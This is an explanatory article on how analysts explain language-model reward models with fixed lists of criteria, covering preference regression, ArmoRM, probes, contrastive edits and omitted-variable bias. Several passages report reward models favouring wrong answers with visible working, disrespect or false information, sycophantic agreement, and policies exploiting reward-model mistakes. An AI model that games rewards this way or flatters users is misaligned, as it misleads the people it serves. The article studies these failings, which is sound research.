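# Explaining language models with pre-defined rubrics, and the behaviours such rubrics miss

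## What a rubric is and how it is used to explain a model

A rubric is a written list of criteria, often with scoring levels, for judging a piece of work. Teachers use rubrics to mark essays, and researchers now use them to judge the output of large language models, the systems behind chatbots. Researchers also use rubrics to explain what training has made a model do. Training pushes a language model towards responses that earn a high score, but the score is a single number that doesn't show which properties of a response it rewards. To find out, an analyst lists properties such as accuracy, politeness and length, and checks how closely the score follows each one. The analyst then reports the properties that matter most, but the report can't include an objective that wasn't on the list.

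*RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of the difficulty. It studies reward models, which give each response a numerical score for use as a training signal. The prompt was to solve 2v − 24 + 26 = 0. The reward model gave 4.812 to an answer that went through two numbered steps and concluded that v = 24, and 2.391 to an answer that just stated v = 4, with "Confidence: 95%" underneath. Both answers are wrong. The equation reduces to 2v + 2 = 0, so v = −1.

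Suppose an analyst has to explain this preference and may answer only "accuracy", "clarity" or "length". Accuracy doesn't explain it (if anything, 4 is closer to −1 than 24 is). The analyst will probably pick clarity, length or both, since the higher-scored answer is longer and better laid out. He et al. instead let a model write its own candidate reasons, one of which was that the response explains the solution step by step. They then had a language model edit the answers. Adding steps to the bare answer raised its score by 1.312, and removing the steps from the other answer lowered its score by 3.586. So the reward model rewards visible working, in this case even though the working leads to a wrong answer. A developer who is told only "clarity" has no reason to worry about that. The edits also changed the length of the answers, so these results don't rule out length as a reason. He et al.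 chose this pair from cases where every proposed reason had passed both edits, so it illustrates the problem but doesn't measure how common it is.

### Training on a reward

The standard method comes from *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), the OpenAI paper that introduced InstructGPT. About 40 contractors wrote example responses, and the researchers trained a language model to imitate those responses. The contractors then ranked four to nine of the model's responses to the same prompt. Each ranking gives a comparison for every pair, so nine responses give 36 comparisons.

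A reward model learns from these comparisons. It is itself a language model, altered so that it outputs one number $r(x,y)$ for a prompt $x$ and a response $y$. Training makes the following quantity as small as possible, on average over all comparisons:

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

Here $y_w$ is the response that people preferred, $y_l$ is the other one, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The gap between two scores determines the predicted odds that a person would prefer one response to the other. If we read the algebra scores this way, their gap of 2.421 means a predicted 92% chance that a person would choose the answer with the steps.

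This formula depends only on the differences between scores, so adding 10 to every score would change nothing. There is therefore no good way to explain why a response scored 4.812, although why it scored higher than another response can be explained. For this reason, *Interpreting Language Reward Models via Contrastive Explanations* (Jiang, Bewley and colleagues, 2024) explains comparisons between responses rather than single scores.

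In the last stage, the language model being trained, called the policy, writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm updates the policy to score higher. PPO (proximal policy optimization) makes responses more likely when they score better than a second trained network, the critic, predicted. GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, drops the critic and compares each response's score with the scores of a group of responses. Ouyang and colleagues also subtracted a penalty from the reward that grows as the policy drifts from its starting point, because a policy optimized too hard for reward ends up exploiting the reward model's mistakes.

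The contractors had written instructions, but the reward model received only their rankings. Anything that influenced those rankings could therefore affect the reward, including taste, haste and unnoticed habits. The contractors agreed about 73% of the time, so their choices depended on much more than the instructions. The instructions also changed. Ouyang and colleagues asked contractors to prioritise helpfulness when labelling the training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluation. Using the evaluation criteria to describe the reward would therefore have given the wrong priorities.

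### Objectives, criteria and residuals

An objective is a property of responses that training rewards, whether or not anyone intended it. Chen, Koyejo and Guestrin (2026), in *Discovering Implicit Large Language Model Alignment Objectives*, define it as a function that takes a prompt and a response and returns a score between 0 and 1. They accept an objective only if a person who reads its description gives nearly the same scores as the function, and if the average score follows a predictable trend across checkpoints (copies of the policy that developers save during training). These tests keep the results readable, but training may well reward something that no short description captures, or something that rises and falls erratically, and the definition would exclude both.

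For rubrics, Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, trace the idea to educational measurement and define a rubric as a structured set of explicit criteria for assessing model outputs. The criteria should be in plain language, separate from one another, and open to independent checking. Some rubrics grade each dimension on a scale. Others break quality down into yes-or-no statements, such as "The answer cites the correct theorem", an example from *Many Voices, One Reward* (2026). The scoring usually falls to an LLM judge, which is a language model with a prompt that tells it to score or compare responses. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, write the total as a weighted sum:

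$$r_{\mathcal{R}}(x,y) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k \, s(c_k, x, y)$$

where $c_k$ is a criterion, $s$ is the score that the judge gives on it, and $w_k$ is its weight. In the version in *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (2026), each $s$ is 0 or 1 and the response with the higher total wins. Give accuracy a weight of 3 and clarity a weight of 1, and the algebra answers come out at 1 and 0, assuming the judge finds only the longer one clear. The rubric picks the same winner as the reward model did, and it still has nothing to say about wrong answers that look worked out.

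A fixed list is a rubric, or a plain set of attributes, that the analyst settles on before examining the model. To use one as an explanation, the analyst scores many responses on every criterion and fits a simple function, such as a linear regression, that predicts the reward from those scores. The residual is the part of the reward that the criteria fail to predict. Coverage is the share of the variation in reward that they do account for:

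$$\text{coverage} = 1 - \frac{\text{variance of the residual}}{\text{variance of the reward}}$$

If the rewards have a variance of 4 and the residuals a variance of 1, coverage is 75%. Coverage is specific to the dataset it is measured on. A list that covers the reward well on summaries of forum posts may cover it poorly on code, where the reward model may respond to other things.

An unlisted objective is one that no criterion on the fixed list describes. Some papers call it an "unknown unknown". It sometimes leaves a large residual, but it can leave almost none if it rises and falls together with a listed objective.

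### Grading, training and explaining

People use rubrics on language models for three purposes, and a missing criterion does different damage in each.

The oldest use of rubrics is grading. Ouyang and colleagues' contractors gave each response an overall mark from 1 to 7 and answered eleven yes-or-no questions about it, such as whether it made things up, gave harmful advice or contained violent content. A fault goes unmarked when a grading rubric has no criterion for it. None of the eleven questions was about length, for example, although Jiang and colleagues list a bias towards longer answers among the known failings of reward models.

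Rubrics can also be used to train a model, with the weighted total as the reward that the policy learns to raise. Shan and Shao give three reasons for this: developers can see why a response scored as it did, they can change what training rewards by editing the text, and the rubric can evolve together with the policy, so that the model keeps improving without outside supervision. A property missing from the rubric adds nothing to the reward, so the policy can neglect it.

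When analysts use a rubric to explain a reward rather than define one, the reward already exists, and they use the list of criteria to find out which behaviours it reinforces. If a criterion is missing, the explanation leaves out something that training has been rewarding. The model has learned the behaviour, but the developers' table of weights doesn't include it.

Studies of grading and training are still relevant to this third purpose because they show how much people leave out when they write criteria in advance. Applying them here takes some care, because someone who writes a grading rubric describes their own standards, while someone who writes a list to explain a reward model has to guess what the model learned from thousands of rankings by other people, which looks like the harder task. If experts forget things that they themselves care about, an analyst's guesses about a reward model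 are unlikely to be more complete.

### The criticism of fixed lists

Chen, Koyejo and Guestrin write in the abstract of *Discovering Implicit Large Language Model Alignment Objectives* that most existing methods rely on pre-defined rubrics and so risk "the omission of 'unknown unknowns'", while the rest fail to find objectives that both cover the model's behaviour comprehensively and cause it. The version of the abstract on the conference page adds "on some dataset", a sensible limit because coverage is only meaningful relative to a dataset.

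An explanation of a model should account for much of the variation in its output (coverage) and identify what causes that variation (causation). It can do either without the other. Suppose a reward model gives higher scores to responses with more correct facts, and those responses also tend to be longer. Length will then account for much of the variation in scores, even though padding a response with empty sentences won't raise its score. Explaining the scores by length would therefore achieve high coverage but identify the wrong cause.

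Another of He and colleagues' examples, with the prompt "Why are waves always on land?", shows the reverse case. A sensible answer scored 4.625 and a muddled one scored −4.156. The sensible answer ended with an offer to be more precise if the user said which type of wave they meant. When the researchers cut that offer, the score fell to 4.312. The offer does cause some of the reward, but cutting it removes less than 4% of the gap between the two answers, so an explanation that gave only this reason would be true but nearly useless. Putting a similar clarifying question into the muddled answer had a larger effect, raising its score by 2.468, though that edit also replaced a stray question about the moon.

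"Cause" can also mean either that a property changes the reward or that it shaped the trained policy. An analyst can test the first by editing a response and scoring it again. This does not test the second, because a policy may never find a behaviour that would have earned a high reward. Testing the second requires training a policy on the proposed objectives and comparing it with the original, as Chen, Koyejo and Guestrin did.

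Chen, Koyejo and Guestrin give two reasons why developers cannot simply write a better list. First, developers usually watch a fixed set of validation prompts, and some behaviours appear only on other inputs. Second, even with all the relevant outputs, people cannot track small shifts across thousands of responses well enough to name every one. The usual attributes are also too coarse, according to He and colleagues, which is a different problem from omission. In the algebra example, "clarity" was arguably on the list and did apply, but it covers numbered steps as well as good grammar and short sentences.

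The criticism is that fixed lists risk missing something important, but only measurement can show how often they do. The alternative that Chen, Koyejo and Guestrin propose, Obj-Disco, also produces a rubric. It searches a model's responses for objectives and ends with a short list of weighted criteria in plain English. The dispute is therefore over whether the analyst should write the list before or after looking at the model.

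### Why analysts use fixed lists anyway

The most obvious advantage of writing the list first is lower cost. *Open Rubric System* (2026) describes LLM judges as a scalable alternative to human evaluation. The software in *Autorubric* (2026) calls a language model once per judge for each criterion, so three judges and fifteen criteria take 45 calls per response, without hiring anyone. The saving is smaller when causal evidence is needed because, as He and colleagues complain, each attribute then needs its own edits and new scores.

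Scoring with a fixed list is also repeatable. Another team can apply the same criteria to the same responses and check whether they get similar scores. *Autorubric* reports agreement between its judges as a sign of reliability. This agreement shows that the judges apply the criteria consistently, but not that the list includes every important criterion.

The strongest reason to use a pre-defined rubric is that it lets analysts compare models. Jiang and colleagues use the same fifteen attributes, including correctness, clarity, harmlessness and verbosity, for every reward model they study, so they can compare how sensitive the models are to each attribute. If each model had its own list of discovered attributes, the analyst would first have to work out whether "more specific practical advice" in one list meant the same thing as "more informative detail" in another. Also, nobody can have fitted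 the list to the results if it existed before the study.

Social scientists face the same choice when they code interviews. They can set categories in advance, which makes batches of transcripts comparable, or draw categories from the transcripts, which can reveal a theme nobody expected. Jiang and colleagues call their list a general starting point for simple conversations and suggest adapting it to the data, which helps an analyst who already has some idea of what the list is missing.

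## Methods that explain a model with a fixed list of attributes

Analysts use fixed lists of attributes in several ways, and a claim such as "this model rewards honesty" means something different under each. They can look for the listed attributes in people's choices between responses, build a reward model from them, search for them in a reward model's internal activations, or edit them in a response and score it again. They can also grade the finished model on the attributes without using the reward.

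### Regressing preferences on named features

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) used regression to study whether people's choices between responses encourage sycophancy, the tendency of AI assistants to seek a user's approval in unwanted ways, such as agreeing with a mistake. They took 15,000 pairs of responses from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF, a public dataset from the AI company Anthropic in which crowdworkers picked the better of two responses. Anthropic's model Claude 2 generated features that might explain the choices, and the researchers merged near-duplicates, leaving 24. These included "truthful", "funny", "concise" and "polite", along with separate features for agreeing with views the user had stated and views the user had only implied.

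GPT-4 then compared the two responses in every pair on every feature. The value $\phi_i$ is +1 if response A has more of feature $i$ than response B, −1 if it has less, and 0 if they are about equal. The probability that people choose A is

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \sigma\Big(\sum_{i} \alpha_i \phi_i\Big)$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function again and $\alpha_i$ is the weight of feature $i$. The fitting procedure assumes at the outset that every weight is probably close to zero, so a feature needs a fair amount of evidence to earn a large one.

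To interpret a weight, suppose that two responses match on every listed feature except feature $i$. The sum is then $\alpha_i$, and people choose the response with more of the feature with probability $\sigma(\alpha_i)$. A weight of 0 gives a probability of 50%. The largest effects that Sharma and colleagues found were about 6 percentage points, which means a probability of about 56% and a weight of about 0.24. Weights add up before the logistic function turns them into a probability, so a response with two such features in its favour would win about 62% of the time. The model controls only for features on the list. If people like long answers and length isn't on the list, the weights of features that long answers tend to have will partly reflect that preference.

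Agreement with the user's views was consistently among the strongest predictors, although truthfulness also made people more likely to choose a response. The regression predicted 71.3% of the choices in a held-out set, and a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data predicted about 72%. The regression's result is good for 24 questions, but the two models may still have relied on different properties.

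Sharma and colleagues also removed features from the list one at a time and refitted the model. The weights of the remaining features changed somewhat, but the general pattern held. This is a sensible check, though it can't test features that were never on the list.

The weights describe the choices in the dataset, not a trained model. When the researchers optimized responses against the reward model used to train Claude 2, some forms of sycophancy increased and others decreased. They suggest this may be because sycophancy is only one of several features the reward model encourages.

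The feature itself is also a problem, since agreeing with a user who is right isn't sycophantic. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) re-examined HH-RLHF using an LLM judge that first decides whether the user's claim is valid. The preferred response was more agreeable in 35.5% of pairs and less agreeable in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 14.5 points for valid factual claims but only 3.4 for invalid claims about morals or relationships. Much of the preference for agreement in this dataset therefore seems to be a preference for agreeing with users who are right.

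The pattern doesn't hold in other data. In Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on responses, the overall gap was 8.6 points, but it reached 23.4 on those same invalid claims. In Community Alignment, whose annotators come from five countries, the overall gap was 1.5 points, and people slightly preferred the less agreeable response when the claim was invalid. These gaps suggest that "agrees with the user" was too coarse a feature for the question, but they don't refute the weights that Sharma and colleagues found, because they aren't adjusted for the other features.

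### From an explanation to a reward model

Go, Kruszewski and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional preference models for aligning LMs*, used the same kind of regression to build a reward model. The researchers chose 13 features, including helpfulness, factuality, readability and sufficient detail, and added the length of the response. A language model gives each response a score from 1 to 10 on each of the 13. The researchers rescale all the scores to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1, and then fit

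$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2) = \sigma\Big(\sum_{c} \lambda_c \,\big[r_c(x,y_1) - r_c(x,y_2)\big]\Big)$$

where $r_c$ is the score on feature $c$ and $\lambda_c$ is its weight. A weight now gives the effect of one standard deviation of the feature. Each response also has its own total, $\sum_c \lambda_c r_c(x,y)$, so the model can rank any number of responses.

Go and colleagues give the example question "What things can I create with java programming?" One response was a full sentence explaining that Java is a programming language for creating applications that run on a computer, and the other was just "Robots". They report GPT-3.5's scores for the responses on five features. The last column below multiplies each feature's weight by the difference in scores.

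| Feature | Weight | Full sentence | "Robots" | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.246 | 1.209 | 0.509 | 0.172 |
| Enough detail | 0.235 | 0.913 | −0.075 | 0.232 |
| Factuality | 0.187 | 1.690 | −0.569 | 0.422 |
| Readability | 0.184 | 0.559 | 0.559 | 0 |
| Considers context | 0.043 | 2.117 | −0.239 | 0.101 |

The contributions add up to about 0.93, so on these five features alone the model would give the full sentence a 72% chance of winning. Helpfulness has the largest weight, but factuality contributes the most here because the two responses differ so much on it. The factuality scores look odd, though. People do program robots in Java, so "Robots" isn't false, and GPT-3.5 may have given it a low score because it is a single word. If so, the contribution listed under factuality is really an effect of detail.

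The weights also depend on which model does the scoring. When Go and colleagues replaced GPT-3.5 with a smaller model, Flan-T5-XL, and kept the same list, the weight on helpfulness fell from 0.246 to 0.037 and the weight on considering context rose from 0.043 to 0.420. The weight on readability went from 0.184 to −0.120, so an analyst would conclude from the first set of scores that people like readable answers and from the second that they mildly dislike them, with the other features equal. Go and colleagues say the order of the features is generally consistent apart from a few exceptions, but these exceptions are large.

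The method did well as a reward model by the standards of 2023. Go and colleagues had a small language model write 16 responses to each prompt and used a reward model to pick the best. They then asked Claude 2, not human judges, to compare the pick with a random response from the same 16. On HH-RLHF, the pick won 81.0% of the time with GPT-3.5 as the scorer and 74.2% with Flan-T5-XL, compared with 58.8% for an ordinary reward model based on Flan-T5-XL.

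A single feature was enough for most of this success. With Flan-T5-XL as the scorer, asking only about helpfulness gave a win rate of 70.7%, compared with 75.4% for six features and 74.2% for all fourteen, with standard errors of around 3 or 4 points. The other features served mainly to explain the reward, since knowing only that people prefer helpful answers doesn't explain much.

A more recent design adds named features to an ordinary reward model instead of replacing it. Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Preference learning in shades of gray*, chose four: the length of the response, its toxicity, whether it is a refusal, and how similar it is in meaning to the prompt. Their reward is

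$$r(x,y) = w^\top h(x,y) + \phi^\top f(x,y) + \text{interaction terms}$$

where $h$ is a language model's representation of the text and $f$ holds the four features. They tested ten language models on HH-RLHF and measured ROC-AUC, which is roughly the chance that a preferred response outscores a rejected one. It was below 0.74 without the features and reached 0.84 with them. The features had weak effects individually and mattered more in combination. Since $h$ can respond to anything in the text, an unlisted objective can still affect the reward, and the weights on the four features won't reveal it.

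### Reward models with named parts

Developers can instead compute the whole reward from scores on a fixed list of attributes. The best-known attempt is ArmoRM, from Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*. It scores each response on 19 attributes taken from eight existing datasets. Helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity come from HelpSteer, while safety, honesty and five criteria for computer code come from other datasets.

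ArmoRM starts from an existing reward model based on Llama-3 8B, with its parameters frozen. A linear layer learns to turn that model's final activations into the 19 ratings. Most of the ratings rise with verbosity, so the researchers subtract some of the verbosity score from each one:

$$r_i' = r_i - \lambda_i \, r_{\text{verbosity}}$$

They choose $\lambda_i$ so that the adjusted score has no correlation with verbosity on one reference dataset, UltraFeedback. Finally, a small gating network reads the prompt and produces 19 weights, none of them negative, that add up to 1. The reward is

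$$R(x,y) = \sum_{i=1}^{19} g_i(x)\, r_i'(x,y)$$

The gating network learns its weights from ten datasets of preferences, with the same kind of pairwise loss as an ordinary reward model.

The gate is there because different prompts call for different priorities. Safety should count for a lot when a user asks for something dangerous and for very little when they want help with algebra. Suppose response A scores 0.9 on safety and 0.3 on helpfulness, and response B scores the reverse. If the gate puts 0.8 on safety and 0.2 on helpfulness, A gets 0.78 and B gets 0.42. If the gate swaps the weights, B gets 0.78 and A gets 0.42.

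This gives an exact breakdown of any single reward, but no single table of weights describes the model. The direction in ArmoRM's activations that raises the reward therefore changes with the prompt, which complicates analysis with *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying the internals of reward models. The library provides an average over the 19 scores as an approximation, and keeps the scores separate for finer analysis.

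ArmoRM scored 89.0 on RewardBench, a benchmark that checks whether a reward model picks the better of two responses. The Llama-3 8B reward model it was built on scored 83.6, and a reward model with 340 billion parameters scored 89.3. So in 2024 a reward model could use named attributes and still be among the most accurate. We can't attribute the improvement to naming the attributes, because ArmoRM also had more training data from the ratings and the ten preference datasets.

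Some of the 19 names explain very little, such as UltraFeedback's "overall score" and another dataset's "overall quality". If the gate puts most of its weight on one of these, the developer learns that the model rewards whatever the original raters liked, but not what they liked. An objective missing from the list could go unnoticed in such a score. The list also has two separate scores for helpfulness, because the researchers kept similar criteria apart when different raters had applied them under different instructions.

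Laguna, Kobalczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Modeling with Active Concept Bottlenecks*, criticise ArmoRM for its repeated concepts and the uneven spread of labels across its datasets, and point out that nobody had tested whether its individual scores were accurate. Their own reward model is a concept bottleneck, which first predicts a set of named concepts and then computes the reward from those predictions alone. They chose ten concepts: helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity, verbosity, instruction following, truthfulness, honesty, safety and readability. As in ArmoRM, the weight given to each concept depends on the prompt.

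The bottleneck needs labels that say which of two responses is more honest, more readable and so on. Ten labels for every pair would be expensive, so training starts with few, and a rule selects which to buy next. The best rule tested was expected information gain, which favours labels that would settle a disagreement between plausible versions of the model. Suppose one version gives a 95% probability that response A is more honest, and another gives 95% to response B. A label would show which version to trust. If both versions give 50%, the pair may be a close call, and the model would learn less from a label.

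Laguna and colleagues tested this on UltraFeedback, using labels from a GPT-4o-based judge instead of people. Over five runs, choosing labels by expected information gain improved the accuracy of the concept scores fastest. A rule that combined uncertainty with influence on the reward came second, and choosing the most uncertain labels made little difference. Accuracy at predicting the preferred response stayed about the same under every rule, so good predictions are weak evidence that the concept scores measure what they are named for. A score labelled "honesty" could measure something else without making the reward less accurate.

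### Probes for named dimensions

Most reward models have no named parts, and an analyst usually can't retrain them. The analyst can instead use a probe, a small classifier trained to predict a label from a model's internal activations. *Probing Preference Representations* (Huo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses probes to build MRMBench, a benchmark with six dimensions. Harmlessness comes from a safety dataset, and helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity come from HelpSteer. The list therefore again depends on what earlier researchers had asked people to rate.

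One example shows what the probes are for. Of two responses to a question about the function of mitochondria, one correctly described them as the powerhouses of the cell and got a reward of 1.23. The other was long, technical and wrong, and got −0.92. The reward model could have scored the first response higher because it was correct, concise or both.

An ordinary reward model uses one set of weights to turn its final activation vector $h$ into a reward, $r = h\,W_r$. To probe for harmlessness, Huo and colleagues freeze the model and train a new set of weights, $W_c$, to predict from the same $h$ whether a response is harmful. They then measure the predictions' accuracy on about 1,000 new responses. The easy version of the benchmark has two labels per dimension, and the hard version has three, such as "harmful", "minorly harmful" and "harmless".

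The best reward model in the easy version averaged 79.6% over the six dimensions. LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct, a chat model included as a baseline, averaged 75.2%, so a model not trained as a reward model already has much of the information. A single model's scores could vary widely between dimensions. RM-Gemma-2B tied for the best score on correctness, with 74.5%, but scored only 54.5% on harmlessness, well below the plain Gemma-2-2B baseline's 68.7%. Huo and colleagues conclude that reward models have trouble capturing several dimensions at once. They also report that a reward model's benchmark score correlates strongly with the quality of the language models trained with it using PPO.

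Five of the reward models scored exactly 90.9% on complexity in the easy version. Different models rarely agree so closely. The probes may have been giving nearly every response the more common label, in which case the score would reflect the mix of labels in the test set more than the models themselves.

A larger difficulty with using probes as explanations is that a probe shows only that the activations contain information about an attribute, not that the reward depends on it. The reward weights $W_r$ and the probe weights $W_c$ can point in quite different directions. If harmful and harmless responses differ only along a direction $v$ for which $v\,W_r = 0$, the probe can tell them apart perfectly even though the difference does not affect the reward.

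Huo and colleagues propose a further step to find which dimensions the model relies on. They group the activations for labelled responses into clusters, such as harmful and harmless, and measure how far a new response lies from the centre of each cluster. They read a short distance as a sign that the reward depends on that dimension. Using these distances during training improved a language model's win rate on AlpacaEval, a test of chat quality, by 5.2 points, so the distances carry useful information. Still, a response can resemble the harmless examples without being rewarded for harmlessness. Sparse autoencoders learn their features from the activations instead of taking named attributes from a dataset, but they also leave open whether the reward depends on a given feature.

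### Edits along named attributes

Jiang and colleagues produce contrastive explanations by changing an attribute to test whether the reward depends on it. They took some of their fifteen attributes from earlier studies and asked language models to suggest the others.

The method starts with a prompt and two responses that a reward model has already scored. For each attribute, GPT-4o identifies the relevant words in the responses, then uses them to rewrite the higher-scoring response to be worse on that attribute and the lower-scoring one to be better. This produces thirty edited responses. The reward model scores each one, and the analyst compares that score with the score of the other original response. If the winner changes, the edit is a counterfactual. For example, it might show that a response would have lost if it had been less harmless. An edit that leaves the winner unchanged is a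 semifactual, which might show that a response would still have won if it had been less polite.

One pair of responses is about betting on dog fights. The reward model, which is open-source and has 0.4 billion parameters, gave the higher score to the response that avoided the question. Edits to that response's harmlessness, relevance and avoidance of an answer made it discuss dog fights more or wander off the subject, and lowered its score enough that the other response won. The other response's score rose when GPT-4o edited it to argue against the betting. In these cases, the reward model behaved as its developers would want.

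Other edits had stranger effects. Disrespectful language towards the user and false information each raised the score of the response that avoided the question. Detailed advice on spotting a winning dog raised the other response's score, in one case above that of the response that had originally scored higher. Jiang and colleagues found a similar preference for disrespect in two reward models with 8 billion parameters.

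When GPT-4o tried to make a response less appropriate and less neutral, it insulted the user, a behaviour that was not on the list of attributes. The researchers noticed the insults by reading the edited text. A fixed list can therefore help reveal behaviours it doesn't include, if someone reads the edits as well as the table of results. The attribute names are less informative than the edits. GPT-4o added arguments against the betting for five different attributes (appropriateness, correctness, harmlessness, neutrality and relevance), so a table would show five reasons where there was arguably only one.

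Jiang and colleagues describe a whole reward model by counting how often an edit to each attribute changes the winner. They did this for three reward models on a dataset of comparisons about harmful requests. The model from the dog-fight example was most sensitive to attributes such as harmlessness and avoiding an answer. It was also the only one of the three trained on that dataset, which is an encouraging check on the method. When the researchers ranked the attributes by their effect on the higher-scoring response, this model's ranking correlated at only 0.16 with that of an earlier version of the same model. The rankings of the earlier version and the third model correlated at 0.68.

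The shared list also shows when two models make the same choice for different reasons. Both versions preferred a response that kept a phone number's owner private. The earlier version changed its choice after edits to appropriateness, sensitivity, relevance, assertiveness or informativeness. The later version changed its choice only after edits to sensitivity or informativeness, which the researchers take as a sign that its choice depended on privacy rather than manners.

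The method doesn't always find an edit that changes the winner. It found one for both responses in 69% of comparisons about harmful requests and 80% of those about helpfulness, but in only 33% for a dataset with much longer responses. Two other ways of editing succeeded in 26% at most. Even when an edit succeeds, adding and removing the proposed attribute may not both have the expected effect. He and colleagues later found that both did for 21% of these explanations on one reward model, compared with 44–48% of the explanations their own method wrote.

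### Scores for whole models

Many fixed lists describe the finished model directly, rather than the reward, which users never see. Value benchmarks such as Value Compass score a model's answers against a list of human values. In an automated audit such as Anthropic's Petri, one language model holds conversations with the model under study, and an LLM judge scores the transcripts on set dimensions. Both methods produce a row of scores for each model. Audit conversations can go in unplanned directions, and someone who reads the transcripts, rather than only the scores, may notice a behaviour that no dimension covers.

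Bhattacharjee and colleagues built a test of this kind for one behaviour, inappropriate agreement with the user. It has 3,298 messages in which a user invites the model to agree with something, on subjects from facts and morals to the user's own work. The judge places each response on a scale of seven types, from a strong challenge to explicit agreement, and checks it against what the researchers recorded about the user's claim. A response counts as inappropriate agreement if it fails to challenge a claim that needs correcting. The judge matched the majority of three human labellers on 92% of 299 responses.

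Across the 14 models tested, placing a profile of the user directly before the message raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points. This result is useful for assistants that remember their users. However, developers can't use the score to identify which part of training produced the behaviour, because the test measures only outputs.

The categories within a test can also be less distinct than their names suggest. Bhattacharjee and colleagues generated each message to apply one of seven kinds of pressure, such as flattery, hostility or persistence. When two other LLM judges checked 210 messages, both detected the intended pressure in 76% of them, but they agreed that it was the main one in only 23%. Breaking down the results by type of pressure would therefore not isolate the effect of flattery or hostility. The researchers acknowledge this and treat the labels as a record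 of how they generated the messages.

Attributes with harmless-sounding names can also include unwanted behaviour. The same researchers had a language model turn values such as supportiveness, empathy and social harmony into grading criteria, then used the criteria to train a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, with GRPO. After 1,000 steps, models trained on rubrics that emphasized such a value showed about 3 percentage points more inappropriate agreement than models trained on matching rubrics that de-emphasized it. The effect is small, and the researchers had picked these twenty values out of 3,602 because they seemed likely to cause it. Values picked at random had effects in both directions. Still, the result suggests that a good score for "supportiveness" may partly reflect agreement that leaves the user worse off.

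### A list that can grow

*AutoMetrics* (2025) falls between fixed lists and open-ended discovery. It starts with a fixed bank of existing metrics, adds criteria that a language model generates for the task, and combines them to match human ratings. The generated criteria can cover attributes that the bank lacks.

With generated criteria, however, an analyst can compare models directly only on the criteria they share. The criteria also need testing on new ratings, since a criterion written to fit one set of examples may not apply to another. The list can grow, but only with criteria the language model suggests, so it can still miss a behaviour.

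The table below shows what an analyst can and can't express with each method, assuming the labels and edits are accurate.

| Method | Who chose the list, and its length | Can express | Can't express |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference regression (Sharma and colleagues) | Claude 2 suggested features and the researchers merged them; 24 | How strongly each feature predicts people's choices when the other listed features are equal | Features outside the list; whether a feature causes the choice |
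| Compositional preference models (Go and colleagues) | The researchers; 13 plus length | A reward as a sum of named scores | Anything that the scorer can't rate with the listed questions |
| Text plus named features (Oprea and Bâra) | The researchers; 4 | The weight of each named feature within a larger reward model | What the reward model takes from the rest of the text |
| ArmoRM (Wang and colleagues) | The makers of eight earlier datasets; 19 | The exact share of each score in the reward for one prompt | One set of weights for all prompts; what lies behind "overall quality" |
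| Concept bottleneck (Laguna and colleagues) | The researchers; 10 | A reward that passes entirely through named concepts | Reasons outside the ten concepts, which can still affect the scores under the wrong name |
| MRMBench (Huo and colleagues) | The makers of two earlier datasets; 6 | Whether a reward model's activations contain information about a dimension | Whether the reward depends on that information |
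| Contrastive explanations (Jiang and colleagues) | Earlier studies and language models; 15 | Whether an edit made in the name of an attribute changes the winner | Which of several changes in the same edit had the effect |
| Value benchmarks and automated audits | The designers of each test; the length varies | How models compare on set values or behaviours | Behaviours without a dimension; which part of training caused a score |
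| *AutoMetrics* | Its designers chose the bank, and a language model adds criteria for each task | Some qualities specific to a task, as well as the standard metrics | Qualities that neither the bank nor the language model names |

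## Why a good fit can hide a missing objective

When an analyst fits weights to a list of criteria, the list can predict the reward almost perfectly and still omit an objective, because a listed criterion that rises and falls with the missing objective can stand in for it. A good fit therefore doesn't show that the list is nearly complete. Sharma and colleagues' 24 features, for example, predicted people's choices about as well as a large reward model did, but they could still be missing an objective.

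### Omitted-variable bias

Econometricians call this problem omitted-variable bias. *Long Story Short* (Chernozhukov, Cinelli and colleagues, 2021) defines it as the difference between the weights from two regressions. The "long" regression includes every relevant variable, and the "short" one leaves out those the researcher couldn't observe.

Suppose a reward model rewards two properties of a response: its detail, $d$, and its permissiveness, $p$, meaning its willingness to discuss illegal or unethical acts. Both scores have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. The long regression is

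$$r = 0.6\,d + 0.3\,p$$

Detailed responses also tend to be permissive, with a correlation of 0.5. This lets us split permissiveness into a part that detail predicts and a part $u$ that is unrelated to detail:

$$p = 0.5\,d + u, \qquad \text{variance of } u = 1 - 0.5^2 = 0.75$$

Substituting this into the reward gives

$$r = 0.6\,d + 0.3\,(0.5\,d + u) = 0.75\,d + 0.3\,u$$

An analyst whose list contains only detail will therefore estimate its weight as 0.75. The true weight is 0.6, and the other 0.15 comes from permissiveness. The residual is $0.3u$, so its variance is 0.09 × 0.75 = 0.0675, and the reward's variance is 0.63. Coverage is 1 − 0.0675/0.63, or about 89%, even though the explanation omits a third of the total weight (0.3 out of 0.9).

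In general, if the listed criterion has a true weight $\beta$, the omitted objective has a weight $\gamma$, and their correlation is $\rho$, then

$$\text{fitted weight} = \beta + \gamma\rho, \qquad \text{variance of the residual} = \gamma^2(1-\rho^2)$$

The table applies these formulas with the true weight on detail fixed at 0.6.

| True weight on permissiveness | Correlation with detail | Fitted weight on detail | Coverage |
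|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | −0.5 | 0.45 | 75.0% |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.60 | 80.0% |
| 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 89.3% |
| 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.87 | 97.8% |
| 0.08 | 0.5 | 0.64 | 98.8% |

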